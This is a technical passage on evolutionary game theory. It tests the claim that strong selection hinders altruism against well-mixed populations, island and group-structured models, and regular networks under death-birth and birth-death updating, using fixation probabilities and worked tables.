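At β = 1, a theorist could correctly report that strong selection opposes tit-for-tat, because a lone tit-for-tat player is less likely to take over than a neutral mutant. The theorist could also correctly report that it favours tit-for-tat, because a lone defector among tit-for-tat players is far less likely still to take over, so the population would spend nearly all its time in the tit-for-tat state. In such cases, *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* compares both strategies' chances of taking over with the neutral value, and describes the outcome as bi-stability when both fall below it.

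A large long-run share can be misleading if the population takes very long to reach it. At β = 1, about 240 tit-for-tat mutants would appear in a population of defectors, on average, before one took over. At β = 5, the average would be about 280 million. The formula gives tit-for-tat a long-run share of almost 100 per cent, but no real population would last long enough to reach it. The figure also assumes no third strategy exists. As *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* points out, unconditional cooperators can easily invade a tit-for-tat population, and defectors can then exploit them.

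When selection is weak, comparing a strategy's chance of taking over with its rival's can also give a different answer from comparing it with a neutral mutant's. Suppose a strategy earns more than its rival only once it makes up 40 per cent of a large population. By the one-third law, weak selection makes a single mutant with this strategy less likely to take over than a neutral one. It is still more likely to take over than a single mutant with the rival strategy, because the rival must reach 60 per cent before it earns more. In the donation game, the two comparisons agree under weak selection because the payoff gap is the same however many altruists there are. McAvoy and colleagues found that the comparisons disagree for altruists on some networks when selection is stronger.

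The comparison with a neutral mutant matters most for the claim about altruism, because it shows whether altruism can get started. The comparison with the rival describes what happens after many mutations, provided mutations are rare.

### Why intensity does not change which strategy leads

In the table, tit-for-tat beats its rival at every intensity. This holds for any pair of strategies in a two-player game under the Fermi rule. The rival's fixation probability divided by the strategy's own is the product of all the γ(i), which is:

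exp(−β × [Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(N − 1)])

The sum in the brackets depends only on the payoffs and the population size, so β can push the ratio further from 1 but not across it. With N = 100, the sum is 730 for tit-for-tat and −102 for the donation game. Because the gap changes linearly, the sum has the same sign as the gap when half the population uses each strategy. The strategy that is ahead at one half therefore has the larger long-run share, whereas weak selection favours a lone mutant over a neutral one exactly when the mutant's strategy is ahead at one third.

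*Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* (Antal, Nowak and Traulsen, 2008) extends the result to any mutation rate, provided mutation is equally likely in both directions. Suppose two strategies A and B earn the same payoff when each makes up half the population. A's payoff advantage when it has i players then equals B's when B has i players. Swapping the names of the strategies therefore leaves every transition probability unchanged, so each strategy makes up half the population on average, whatever the selection intensity or mutation rate. Any increase in A's payoffs raises the chance of gaining an A-player and lowers the chance of losing one, which makes A more common than B on average.

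The argument requires that a player's payoff be the sum or average of what it earns from each partner, and that only payoff differences affect who reproduces or who copies whom. The Fermi rule and the exponential Moran process meet both requirements. In *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, Wu and colleagues state that the ranking stays the same under any imitation process of this kind. The ranking can change when more than two players interact at once or more than two strategies compete.

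A linear fitness map in the Moran process can also make the favored strategy change with selection intensity in a two-player game. Suppose two partners who both join a venture earn 2 each, a lone participant loses 1, and anyone who stays out earns nothing. In a population of ten, participants earn more than non-participants when half the population takes part, and with exponential fitness they have the larger long-run share at every β. With fitness equal to 1 + δ × payoff, they have it only up to δ ≈ 0.83. Above that, a lone participant's fitness is so close to zero that participation almost never spreads.

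Population size can also change which strategy has the larger share. Antal and colleagues give an example with the payoffs AA = 10, AB = 3, BA = 11 and BB = 1, where AB is the payoff of an A-player who meets a B-player. Strategy A has the larger share in populations of 19 or more, strategy B has the larger share in populations of 17 or fewer, and the shares are equal at 18.

For a two-player game with two strategies, a modeller can therefore find which strategy has the larger long-run share by calculating at a single selection intensity. Comparing the altruist's chance of taking over with a neutral mutant's still requires a calculation over the whole range of intensities.

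### What strong selection does

The first terms of the general formula give an upper limit for any mutant:

ρ < 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ(1)))

If a lone mutant earns less than the residents, Δ(1) is negative, and the limit falls towards zero as β grows. Strong selection therefore prevents any strategy that starts at a disadvantage from taking over, even if it would do well once common. This is the simplest form of Mullon and Lehmann's argument. In a well-mixed population, it applies to tit-for-tat as much as to altruism.

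Della Rossa, Dercole and Vicini (2017), in *Extreme Selection Unifies Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite and Infinite Populations*, worked out what happens in every two-player game with two strategies, leaving aside exact ties. Once selection is strong enough, only three outcomes remain, the same three that occur in very large populations:

- One strategy earns more both when rare and when common. It takes over quickly and the other has almost no chance, as in the donation game.
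- Each strategy earns more when it is rare, as in the snowdrift game. The strategy that is ahead at one half takes over almost certainly, but the time this takes grows exponentially with intensity.
- Each strategy earns more when it is common, as with tit-for-tat and constant defection. Neither is likely to replace the other.

At lower intensities and in smaller populations, four more outcomes are possible, including one in which both strategies are more likely to take over than a neutral mutant. Della Rossa and colleagues tested 100,000 games with random payoffs between 0 and 1. These four outcomes made up fewer than one in 1,000 games at every population size only when the intensity reached about 10,000. The β estimated from the German students, converted to the same payoff scale, is about 2, so predictions for the limit of strong selection may be of little use for understanding real behaviour.

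Some authors use "strong selection" for something much milder. Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues (2006) used expected payoff as fitness, which is the highest intensity that the map 1 − δ + δ × payoff allows. A lone tit-for-tat player then has a fitness of 9, only about 10 per cent below the defectors' 10.04, and takes over with probability 0.042, close to the Fermi rule's result at β = 0.1. Nowak and colleagues used the same map in their original study, and under it tit-for-tat is more likely than a neutral mutant to take over a population of 100, even at the maximum intensity. A study limited to that map would not show the harm that strong selection does to tit-for-tat in a population of this size.

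## Testing the claim in populations divided into groups

In a well-mixed population, an altruist has a lower payoff than a defector no matter how many altruists there are, so selection intensity affects only how strongly selection acts against altruism. Dividing the population into groups can change this, because altruists are more likely to have altruistic neighbours when offspring stay near their parents. Mullon and Lehmann made their claim about a population of this kind, and their model is simple enough to solve at any selection intensity.

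### The island model

They used the island model, which goes back to the geneticist Sewall Wright in 1931. The population consists of infinitely many groups of n adults, and each step has four parts:

1. Adults interact within their group. An altruist pays c, and its n − 1 neighbours share the benefit b. With i altruists in the group, each altruist earns b(i − 1)/(n − 1) − c and each defector earns bi/(n − 1).
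2. Every adult produces a very large number of offspring, in proportion to 1 + δ × payoff.
3. Each offspring moves to another group with probability m and otherwise stays.
4. One random adult dies in each group, and the offspring present compete for its place.

Suppose a single altruist appears. While altruists are rare, no others migrate into its group, and immigrant defectors keep winning places there, so the altruist's local lineage eventually dies out. Before it does, some of the altruist's offspring may win places in other groups. Each of these emigrants is a lone altruist among defectors and starts the process again.

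Altruism therefore spreads if a local lineage leaves more than one successful emigrant on average before it dies out. A neutral mutant's lineage leaves exactly one. Mullon and Lehmann's invasion fitness is the expected number of successful emigrants minus one. They calculated that number by multiplying the steps the group spends with i altruists by the successful emigrants that i altruists produce per step, and summing over every i from 1 to n.

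### Relatedness and local competition

When selection is weak, altruism spreads if

c/b < (1 − m)/(n + 1 − m)

With n = 2 and m = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.31, so an altruist with c = 1 needs a benefit above 3.2. With n = 10, it needs a benefit above 12.1.

Hamilton's rule alone would give a much lower figure. In this model, relatedness is the probability that two group members descend from the same ancestor within the group. Without selection, it equals (1 − m)/(1 + m(n − 1)). For n = 2 and m = 0.1, relatedness is 0.82, so rb > c would require a benefit about 1.2 times the cost.

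The difference comes from local competition. An altruist adds b − c to its group's output of offspring, in units of δ. A share 1 − m of the extra offspring stay at home, where they mostly compete with the altruist's own family. Including this loss, the condition becomes:

rb − c > (1 − m) × r × (b − c)

With b = 3 and c = 1, the left-hand side is 1.45 and the right-hand side is 1.47, so the condition for altruism narrowly fails. The fraction (1 − m)/(n + 1 − m) is relatedness after this correction.

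In some life cycles, competition cancels the whole advantage. Kanwal and Gardner (2022) note in *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* that this happens in the simplest models, where individuals disperse with a fixed probability. In the island model above, however, only one adult dies at a time, so parents live alongside their offspring. This raises relatedness enough to leave altruists a small net gain.

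### Groups of two at any intensity

For n = 2, Mullon and Lehmann found an exact condition. Writing z for (1 − m)(b − c), it can be rearranged as:

(z − 2c)(1 + δz) > cδ²z²

As δ approaches zero, this becomes z > 2c, the weak-selection condition. The right-hand side is positive at any higher intensity, so altruism needs a larger benefit. The table gives the benefit needed when m = 0.1 and c = 1. The other columns show what happens to a founder's lineage when b = 4, which is enough under weak selection.

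| δ | Benefit needed | Chance that a second altruist appears before the founder dies | Emigrants from a pair before it loses a member | Emigrants per lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 3.22 | 45% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 3.26 | 36% | 1.7 | 1.06 |
| 0.25 | 3.44 | 25% | 2.9 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 4.14 | 13% | 5.9 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 13.1 | 2% | 12.7 | 0.27 |
| 1 | none suffices | 0% | 14.8 | 0 |

As in the earlier example of a patch of two, pairs of altruists become more productive as δ rises, but fewer founders survive to form such pairs.

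Weak selection allows altruism to spread at the smallest benefit, but the last column shows that when the benefit is 4, a lineage does best at an intensity δ of about 0.25. As δ approaches zero, a lineage leaves barely more than one emigrant, and nearly all such lineages die out by chance. Mullon and Lehmann's claim is therefore about which benefits are large enough for altruism to spread, not about which intensity gives a given altruist the best prospects.

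### How accurate the weak-selection condition is

Mullon and Lehmann measured the error of the weak-selection condition as the difference between the highest c/b it allows and the true maximum. For n = 2 and c = 1, they proved that this error is at most 4δ²(1 − m)/(3 − m)². With m = 0.1, this limit is 0.004 at δ = 0.1 and 0.11 at δ = 0.5, and the actual errors are 0.004 and 0.07, respectively.

The error is smaller when groups are large or migration is high. The proposed explanation is that chance within a group then has less effect on the lineage's fate, making the outcome less sensitive to selection intensity.

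This robustness partly reflects the choice of measure. Large groups and high migration also reduce the threshold itself, and when the threshold is small, the error in it must be small too. The approximation improves much less when the error is measured in the benefit an altruist needs. At m = 0.1, going from weak selection to δ = 0.5 raises the required benefit by 29 per cent in groups of two (from 3.2 to 4.1) and by 21 per cent in groups of ten (from 12.1 to 14.7). In groups of two with m = 0.9, it rises by 39 per cent, from 21 to 29. At δ = 0.1, the increase is under 2 per cent for groups of two at either migration rate, so the approximation's reliability depends mainly on δ being small.

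### Exponential fitness reverses the result

Mullon and Lehmann used a linear fitness map, but their formulas for births and deaths also work with the exponential one. For groups of two with c = 1, the benefit needed is then:

| Intensity (δ or β) | Linear, m = 0.1 | Exponential, m = 0.1 | Linear, m = 0.5 | Exponential, m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 3.22 | 3.22 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.1 | 3.26 | 3.17 | 5.07 | 4.45 |
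| 0.5 | 4.14 | 3.09 | 6.66 | 3.69 |
| 1 | none suffices | 3.06 | none suffices | 3.47 |

With exponential fitness, stronger selection lets altruism spread at smaller benefits. The reversal already appears at β = 0.1, so it does not depend on extreme intensities. It occurs because the exponential curve bends upward, so the high payoffs of pairs raise fitness more than the low payoff of a lone altruist lowers it.

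The same holds in larger groups. When selection is very strong, a founder's group fills with altruists with a probability proportional to exp(−β((n − 1)c + b)). Such a group produces emigrants at a rate proportional to exp(β(b − c)) and lasts for a time proportional to the same quantity. Multiplying the three terms gives exp(β(b − (n + 1)c)), so altruism spreads if b is greater than (n + 1)c, whatever the migration rate. Under weak selection, b must exceed (1 + n/(1 − m))c, which is always a higher threshold.

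A lone altruist still usually fails under strong selection. At β = 1, m = 0.1 and b = 3.1, a lineage leaves 1.04 emigrants on average, but only 1.6 per cent of founders gain a partner before they die, and at least 94 per cent leave no emigrants. The average exceeds 1 only because each pair leaves about 61 emigrants. Altruism can therefore spread, but it would typically take many mutations for one lineage to succeed.

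### Altruism that spreads by copying

Mullon and Lehmann also modelled cultural transmission. In each step, one individual per group reconsiders its behaviour. With probability 1 − m it copies a member of its own group, possibly itself, and otherwise it copies someone from another group. In either case, it favours individuals with higher payoffs, choosing each with probability proportional to exp(δ × payoff).

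Altruism then fails at every intensity. Under weak selection the invasion fitness is −δ(1 − r)c/m, which does not depend on the benefit. For n = 2, they proved that invasion fitness is negative at any intensity and for any benefit, and numerical results for larger groups followed the same pattern. With b = 4, c = 1 and m = 0.1, a lineage leaves 0.98 new altruists in other groups at δ = 0.01, 0.83 at δ = 0.1 and 0.39 at δ = 0.5.

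Copying and births give different results because their life cycles differ. In the island model, an altruistic group produces more offspring, which crowd out immigrants and help the group keep its places. In the copying model, people look outside their group with a fixed probability m, however well their own group is doing, so local competition cancels the benefit completely.

This example supports the modest reading of the claim, because altruism does less badly when selection is weak. It is poor evidence for the ambitious reading, because weak selection never favours altruism here, so there is no advantage for strong selection to remove.

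### Groups that split

Traulsen, Shoresh and Nowak (2008), in *Analytical Results for Individual and Group Selection of Any Intensity*, solved a model in which G groups, each with at most n members, compete. Individuals reproduce in proportion to exp(β × payoff), and each offspring joins its parent's group. When a group exceeds n members, it usually loses a random member, but with a small probability it splits in two and a random group disappears. Productive groups exceed the limit more often, so they split more often.

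If splitting is rare, one type takes over each group before the group divides. A lone altruist must first take over its own group, which is the well-mixed problem of the previous section, and then its group must take over the population. The fixation probability is the product of the two chances. For the donation game, the altruist's fixation probability divided by the defector's is:

exp(β × [(G − 2)(b − c) − nc])

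Altruists are more likely than defectors to take over if b/c is greater than 1 + n/(G − 2). The selection intensity β can't change this condition, because it multiplies the whole bracket. Under a linear fitness map, the same condition holds only for weak selection.

Consider 100 individuals in ten groups of ten, with b = 3 and c = 1. The condition requires b/c to exceed 2.25, so it holds. The fixation probabilities and long-run share are:

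| β | Lone altruist takes over | Lone defector takes over | Altruists' long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.0103 | 0.0097 | 51% |
| 0.07 | 0.0110 | 0.0072 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.0077 | 0.0023 | 77% |
| 1 | 0.0000039 | 0.0000000097 | 99.8% |

In a single well-mixed group of 100, the altruists' long-run share at β = 0.01 was 27 per cent. In the divided population, it is above one half and grows with selection intensity, which contradicts the claim. A lone altruist's chance of taking over instead peaks near β = 0.07, falls below the neutral value at about 0.13, and then collapses.

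Traulsen and colleagues argue that comparing a mutant with a neutral one is no longer meaningful when selection is strong, because both types then almost never take over. But the comparison still shows how hard it is for altruism to get started. At β = 1, about 256,000 altruistic mutants would appear on average before one took over a population of defectors.

The exact formulas assume that groups rarely split and that nobody moves between them. In simulations, more frequent splitting helped altruists. Groups were then smaller on average, and mixed groups sometimes split into parts that contained only altruists.

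### Groups that reproduce whole

*Two-level Fisher-Wright framework with selection and migration* (Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha, 2011) combines migration with competition between groups. Each new group of n members descends from one group in the previous generation, chosen with probability proportional to its average fitness. Individuals in that group become parents in proportion to their own fitness, and then a fraction m of all individuals move to random groups. Fitness is 1 + δ × payoff, as in Mullon and Lehmann's model.

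Schonmann and colleagues studied the highest migration rate at which altruism can still spread from a single mutant. They found that this critical rate does not always change in one direction as selection gets stronger, and often rises substantially when selection is strong. Their result appeared three years before Mullon and Lehmann's paper and contradicts that paper's generalisation to other life cycles.

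The effect is easy to check in groups of two with b = 3 and c = 1. Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2013), in *Altruism Can Proliferate through Population Viscosity despite High Random Gene Flow*, give a critical migration rate of 0.289 for this case at δ = 0.3. Their method gives the following values at other intensities:

| δ | Critical migration rate |
|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.293 |
| 0.15 | 0.280 |
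| 0.3 | 0.289 |
| 0.5 | 0.321 |
| 0.9 | 0.403 |

Conditions are slightly worse for altruists under mild selection than under very weak selection, which agrees with Mullon and Lehmann. Above δ ≈ 0.3, conditions are better than under very weak selection, even though the fitness map is linear.

The two models differ in how altruists reach new groups. In the island model, every emigrant arrives alone and gains an altruistic neighbour only by chance, so an altruist in each new group faces the same difficulty as the first one did. When groups reproduce whole, a pair of altruists produces new pairs of altruists. At δ = 0.9, such a pair leaves 2.8 daughter groups on average, some of which migration then breaks up.

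The original founder still needs luck to produce a pair in the next generation. Only about one founder in 760 does so at δ = 0.9, and none do at δ = 1. Strong selection therefore widens the conditions under which altruism can spread but makes it much less likely to spread from any one founder, as in the island model with exponential fitness.

### Altruism that depends on the group

Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2012), in *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow*, studied a more flexible behaviour in the same population structure. Each group plays a public goods game for T rounds on average. Altruists contribute in the first round, and afterwards only if at least a given fraction of the group contributed in the previous round. If that fraction is no higher than c/b, the behaviour is altruism in the strict sense, because any altruist would earn more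 over its lifetime by always defecting.

For large groups and weak selection, they derived an equation for the relatedness that altruism needs in order to spread. If altruists stop when fewer than c/b of the group contribute, the critical relatedness r satisfies:

c/b − r = (T − 1) × r × (1 − c/b)^(1/r)

With one round, this condition is Hamilton's rule. If the cost is a third of the benefit, the required relatedness falls from 33 per cent with one round to 18 per cent with 10 rounds, 11 per cent with 100 and 7 per cent with 1,000.

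Altruism can spread at such low relatedness because relatives are unevenly distributed among groups. If one neighbour of an altruist is a relative, the others are more likely to be relatives too, since a single family may have come to dominate the group. Some groups therefore contain many altruists even when average relatedness is low. Altruists in those groups keep contributing for many rounds, while those elsewhere stop after one. Earlier work by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson left out this effect because it treated each neighbour as an independent draw, which implied that every large group would contain about the average share of altruists.

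These results show that conditional altruism does well under weak selection, but not that it does best there. For groups of 50 with b = 3 and c = 1, the critical migration rate varied with δ. Schonmann and colleagues took this as a reason to study strong selection as well.

Repetition also changes which intensities count as weak. Over 1,000 rounds, with b = 3 and c = 1, each member of an all-altruist group earns 2,000. At δ = 0.001 its fitness is 3, three times that of a defector in a group without altruists. The 2013 paper therefore uses δT to compare games of different lengths.

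### How far the generalisation holds

Mullon and Lehmann extended their claim to other life cycles on the grounds that a rare altruist always needs luck at first. This argument assumes that only two types compete, that altruism starts with a single founder and is costly while rare, and that emigrants travel alone. It also leaves out how much altruists gain once they have gathered. When fitness is exponential or groups reproduce whole, that gain can grow faster with selection intensity than the founder's difficulty does.

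Their support comes partly from Antal and colleagues' finding that selection intensity does not change which of two strategies is more common in a well-mixed population. That finding compares altruists with defectors over the long run, so it provides little evidence about whether a lone altruist's lineage will grow. Wu and colleagues found that, with more than two strategies, results obtained under weak selection often do not hold at higher intensities.

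Simulations better support the narrower conclusion that weak-selection thresholds remain useful at moderate intensities. Mullon and Lehmann cite simulations of limited dispersal in which the weak-selection approximation worked at δ = 0.01 and, in some scenarios, up to 0.2.

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2020), in *The cancellation effect at the group level*, studied groups arranged in a ring, in which individuals reproduce within groups, whole groups reproduce, and neighbouring groups exchange members. They calculated the benefit required for altruism to evolve under weak selection, then simulated the model at selection intensities of 0.1 and 0.5. The simulations suggested that the weak-selection results were still informative at these intensities.

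They also found that altruism needs a larger benefit when groups compete mainly with their neighbours. Altruistic groups then tend to face other altruistic groups, which are harder to displace. Models in which every group competes equally with every other, such as the splitting model above, therefore make altruism look easier to evolve than it is when competition is local.

Populations of changing size fit Mullon and Lehmann's expectation better. Like Constable and colleagues, Houchmandzadeh and Vallade (2012), in *Selection for altruism through random drift in variable size populations*, found that drift gives an advantage to altruists who increase the number of individuals a habitat can support. Strong selection would outweigh this advantage.

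## Testing the claim on regular networks

Individuals occupy the nodes of a network and play the donation game with their neighbours, the individuals they are linked to. Offspring can only take a node next to their parent, whereas in the island model those that stayed at home could take any place in their group. In a regular network everyone has the same number of neighbours, k. A ring has k = 2, and a square grid whose edges wrap around has k = 4. An altruist gives each neighbour b and loses c each time, and an individual's payoff is the sum over all its neighbours.

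### Death-birth and birth-death

Two update rules dominate work on networks:

- Death-birth: a random individual dies, and its neighbours compete for the empty place with chances proportional to their fitness.
- Birth-death: one individual from the whole population reproduces, with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour.

In a well-mixed population, the two rules give almost the same results. On a network they differ because they make different individuals compete.

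Under birth-death updating, the number of altruists changes only when an altruist's offspring replaces a neighbouring defector or a defector's offspring replaces a neighbouring altruist. In either case, the altruist has helped the defector it competes with. On a ring with b = 3 and c = 1, the altruist at the edge of a block of altruists has a payoff of 3 − 2 = 1, and the defector next to it has a payoff of 3.

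Under death-birth, the neighbours of the dead individual compete to fill the vacant site, and they are usually not neighbours of each other. When the defector at the edge dies, the altruist with a payoff of 1 competes with the next defector along, which earns 0 because it has no altruistic neighbour.

Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024), in *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, describe the difference in terms of distance. Under weak selection and death-birth updating, a strategy spreads if its users earn more than individuals two steps away. When individuals copy a neighbour by the Fermi rule, a strategy's users must earn more than their immediate neighbours.

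Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, showed that the Fermi rule and birth-death updating lead to the same equation under weak selection. The Fermi rule and the exponential Moran process are the safest choices in a well-mixed population, but neither helps altruists on a regular network. A modeller who tried only those two would conclude that networks do not help altruists.

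Altruism can be favoured even when the whole population competes. Pavlogiannis, Chatterjee and colleagues (2015), in *Cellular cooperation with shift updating and repulsion*, discuss a "shift" rule for cells on a ring. A cell reproduces with a chance proportional to its fitness, a random cell dies, and the cells between them shift along to make room. In a large population, this rule favours altruists whenever b exceeds c. Only the two defectors at the edges of a block of altruists receive benefits, so the defectors' total payoff stays at 2b however large the population is, while every altruist inside the block earns a positive payoff. With enough altruists inside, reproduction therefore favours altruists as a group. Their offspring can push the edge of the block outwards, whereas under birth-death updating the offspring of inner altruists only replace other altruists. On a two-dimensional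 grid, shifting breaks up the blocks, and the advantage disappears unless cells of different types repel each other.

### The rule b/c > k

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found that under death-birth and weak selection, altruists do better than a neutral mutant if b/c is greater than k. Their result is for populations much larger than k, and the derivation runs roughly as follows:

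1. Track two quantities: the share of altruists, x, and the chance that a random neighbour of an altruist is also an altruist. Ignore any influence from individuals further away. This simplification is called pair approximation.
2. When selection is weak, x changes slowly, because only payoffs push it in one direction. The second quantity changes quickly, because offspring land next to their parents whatever the payoffs. It settles at x + (1 − x)/(k − 1).
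3. The chance that a defector's neighbour is an altruist is lower by exactly 1/(k − 1). Among its other k − 1 neighbours, an altruist therefore has one more altruist than a defector has, on average.
4. Let an altruist and a defector compete for an empty place. The dead individual treated both alike, so it drops out. The altruist receives b more than the defector and pays kc, and it leads if b is greater than kc.

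For instance, if each individual has four neighbours and 1 per cent of the population are altruists, an average of 34 per cent of an altruist's neighbours are altruists, compared with 0.7 per cent of a defector's.

For the donation game, their formula for a lone altruist's fixation probability reduces to about 1/N + (β/2)(b − kc). In a large well-mixed population, the term b − kc would be replaced by −c. The ambitious reading of the claim therefore holds here, because weak selection favours altruists over a neutral trait if b/c exceeds k.

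Under birth-death, step 4 fails. The altruist has one more altruist among its other neighbours than the defector does, but the defector also has the altruist itself as a neighbour, so both receive the same benefit and the altruist's payoff is lower by kc. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that altruists then do worse than a neutral mutant for any b and c. When they let individuals keep their own strategy instead of copying a neighbour, the condition became b/c > k + 2, because a defector at the edge of a block has a higher payoff than an altruist there and so is less likely to switch.

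They checked the death-birth rule with a million simulation runs per setting, at a selection intensity of 0.01, in populations of 100 and 500 with between two and ten neighbours. The condition b/c > k was necessary but not quite sufficient, and the gap shrank in the larger population. An earlier model by Minus van Baalen and David Rand, with empty sites on the network, gives a threshold of k²/(k − 1), or 5.3 for four neighbours. That model shows only whether a few altruists can increase, whereas a fixation probability covers the whole process until the last defector is replaced.

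In *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019) derived similar conditions under weak selection for networks with links of unequal strength, provided that the link strengths add up to the same total at every node. These conditions use an "effective degree" in place of the number of neighbours.

### The replicator equation on graphs

Ohtsuki and Nowak used the same approximation to find how the share of each strategy changes in a very large regular network with k of at least 3. The result is the ordinary replicator equation with a modified payoff matrix. For the donation game, one adds an amount m to the payoff of an altruist who meets a defector, and subtracts m from the payoff of a defector who meets an altruist:

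- death-birth: m = [kb − (k + 2)c] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)]
- birth-death: m = −2c/(k − 2)

With b = 5, c = 1 and four neighbours, m is 1.4 under death-birth and −1 under birth-death:

| Payoff to | Well-mixed | Death-birth | Birth-death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist who meets an altruist | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Altruist who meets a defector | −1 | 0.4 | −2 |
| Defector who meets an altruist | 5 | 3.6 | 6 |
| Defector who meets a defector | 0 | 0 | 0 |

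With b = 5, an altruist under death-birth updating earns 0.4 more than a defector against either partner, so altruists take over. Under birth-death updating, it earns 2 less, twice its disadvantage in a well-mixed population. With b = 3, m under death-birth updating is only 0.6, and the altruist earns 0.4 less than a defector. As the number of neighbours k grows, m shrinks to zero and the equation reduces to the ordinary replicator equation.

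The amount m measures local competition. Part of it comes from what each strategy earns against its own kind, which matters because players with the same strategy tend to be neighbours. The rest comes from what each strategy gives the other, which matters because helping a neighbour can mean helping a competitor. The two parts have equal weight under birth-death updating. Under death-birth updating, the first has k + 1 times the weight of the second, which is why altruists can win.

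In other prisoner's dilemmas, the network can let cooperators and defectors coexist or make the outcome depend on the starting share of cooperators. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 5, mutual defection pays 1, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 8 while the cooperator gets 0. Under death-birth updating with three neighbours, the population settles at half cooperators. If mutual cooperation instead pays 15, mutual defection pays 8, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 16 while the cooperator still gets 0, cooperators take over only if their starting share is above five sevenths.

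Selection intensity β affects only the speed of evolution in this equation, as in the well-mixed case. Here, though, that is because the derivation assumes weak selection and keeps only the terms proportional to β. Checking whether b/c > k still holds when β is large requires a separate calculation.

### The ring at any intensity

That calculation is possible on a ring. The descendants of a lone altruist always form one unbroken block, so the number of altruists describes the population completely and the general fixation formula applies. (Pair approximation itself breaks down at k = 2, and Ohtsuki and colleagues also treated the ring separately.) Take death-birth with fitness exp(β × payoff), and a block with at least three altruists and at least three defectors outside it:

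- The block grows if the defector at its edge dies and the altruist next to it, with payoff b − 2c, beats a defector with payoff 0.
- It shrinks if the altruist at its edge dies and the defector next to it, with payoff b, beats an altruist with payoff 2b − 2c.

In both contests the altruist leads by b − 2c, so the block is exp(β(b − 2c)) times as likely to grow as to shrink. When b exceeds 2c, the block tends to grow at every intensity, and stronger selection only makes its growth more reliable.

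The lone founder is in a different position. It earns −2c, and when one of its neighbours dies it competes with a defector that earns 0. The chance that it gains a neighbour before it dies is 2/(3 + exp(2βc)), which does not depend on the benefit at all. For a ring of 100 with b = 3 and c = 1:

| β | Founder gains a neighbour before it dies | A large block grows at its next change | Lone altruist takes over |
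|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% | 50.2% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 52% | 7.0% |
| 0.4 | 38% | 60% | 12.1% |
| 1 | 19% | 73% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 88% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.009% | 99.3% | 0.0045% |

A neutral mutant takes over 1 per cent of the time. The altruist's chance of taking over peaks at 12 per cent under intermediate selection, near β = 0.4, and falls below 1 per cent at about β = 2.2.

Multiplying the ratios for all block sizes shows that a lone defector is exp(β[4c − (N − 4)(b − 2c)]) times as likely to take over as a lone altruist. Altruists therefore have the larger long-run share if b/c is greater than 2 + 4/(N − 4), which is 2.04 on a ring of 100 and 2.67 on a ring of ten. This threshold does not depend on the intensity of selection. Above it, stronger selection raises the altruists' share, so by this measure even the modest reading of the claim fails. In the example, the share is 72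 per cent at β = 0.01 and 99.99 per cent at β = 0.1.

Mullon and Lehmann's pattern reappears in the benefit needed to lift a lone altruist's chance of fixation above the neutral 1/N. On a ring of 100 with c = 1, that benefit is 2.04 under very weak selection, 2.08 at β = 1 and 2.40 at β = 2. Above β ≈ 2.3, no benefit is large enough. These results depend on the length of the ring. Under strong selection, the altruist's chance of fixation is close to exp(−2βc) whatever the population size, and this exceeds 1/N on a long enough ring. On a very long ring, the benefit needed is 2c at every intensity of selection.

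On the ring a lineage faces the founder's difficulty only once, whereas in the island model every emigrant faced it again.

Under birth-death, the altruist at the edge of a block earns 2c less than the neighbouring defector, so blocks of altruists tend to shrink at every selection intensity. In the same ring of 100, a lone altruist has a 0.3 per cent chance of taking over at β = 0.01 and a chance of about three in ten billion at β = 0.1. The Fermi rule gives identical figures.

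Strong selection can almost stop the process. Suppose β = 5 and a block of altruists fills half the ring. Altruists inside the block earn 4, more than anyone else, so nearly all births are theirs, and their offspring replace other altruists. The block's edges move in about one step in 7,000, compared with one in 50 without selection. A lone defector among altruists earns 6 and soon has an offspring beside it, but the two then earn only 3 each and almost stop spreading. McAvoy and colleagues mention an earlier result that a community of cooperators on a ring can resist a defector under strong selection. In the donation game this resistance only delays the defectors, because when an edge does move, they gain ground about 22,000 times as often as the altruists.

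### Splitting the benefit or giving it to one neighbour

McAvoy and colleagues calculated exact fixation probabilities under death-birth updating on a ring of ten, with b = 4 and c = 1, for altruists who distribute their help in different ways. One type loses c once and splits b equally between its two neighbours. Every payoff is then half what it was with the altruists above, which has the same effect as halving β. Another type loses c once and gives the whole of b to one neighbour, chosen at random each time. Each neighbour receives b/2 on average either way, and under weak selection the two types do equally well.

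At higher intensities they part. Altruists who split the benefit stay favoured over defectors at every intensity, and those who concentrate it lose that advantage once selection is strong. The fixation formula gives these figures for the same ring, where a neutral mutant takes over 10 per cent of the time:

| β | Split: lone altruist takes over | Split: altruists' long-run share | One neighbour: lone altruist takes over | One neighbour: altruists' long-run share |
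|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.0% | 60% | 11.9% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 17.3% | 88% | 14.7% | 76% |
| 1 | 17.2% | 98% | 11.6% | 70% |
| 2 | 10.0% | 99.97% | 3.9% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.7% | nearly 100% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The long-run share of those who pick one neighbour falls below one half at about β = 1.5.

The reason is what happens when an altruist next to a pair of defectors dies. If altruists split their help between both neighbours, the nearer defector has received b/2 = 2 and the altruist on the other side has earned b − c = 3, so under strong selection the defector almost never wins the empty site. If altruists help one neighbour at a time, half the time the dead altruist had given its whole benefit to the defector, which has 4. The altruist on the other side has at most 3, so the defector wins however strong selection is.

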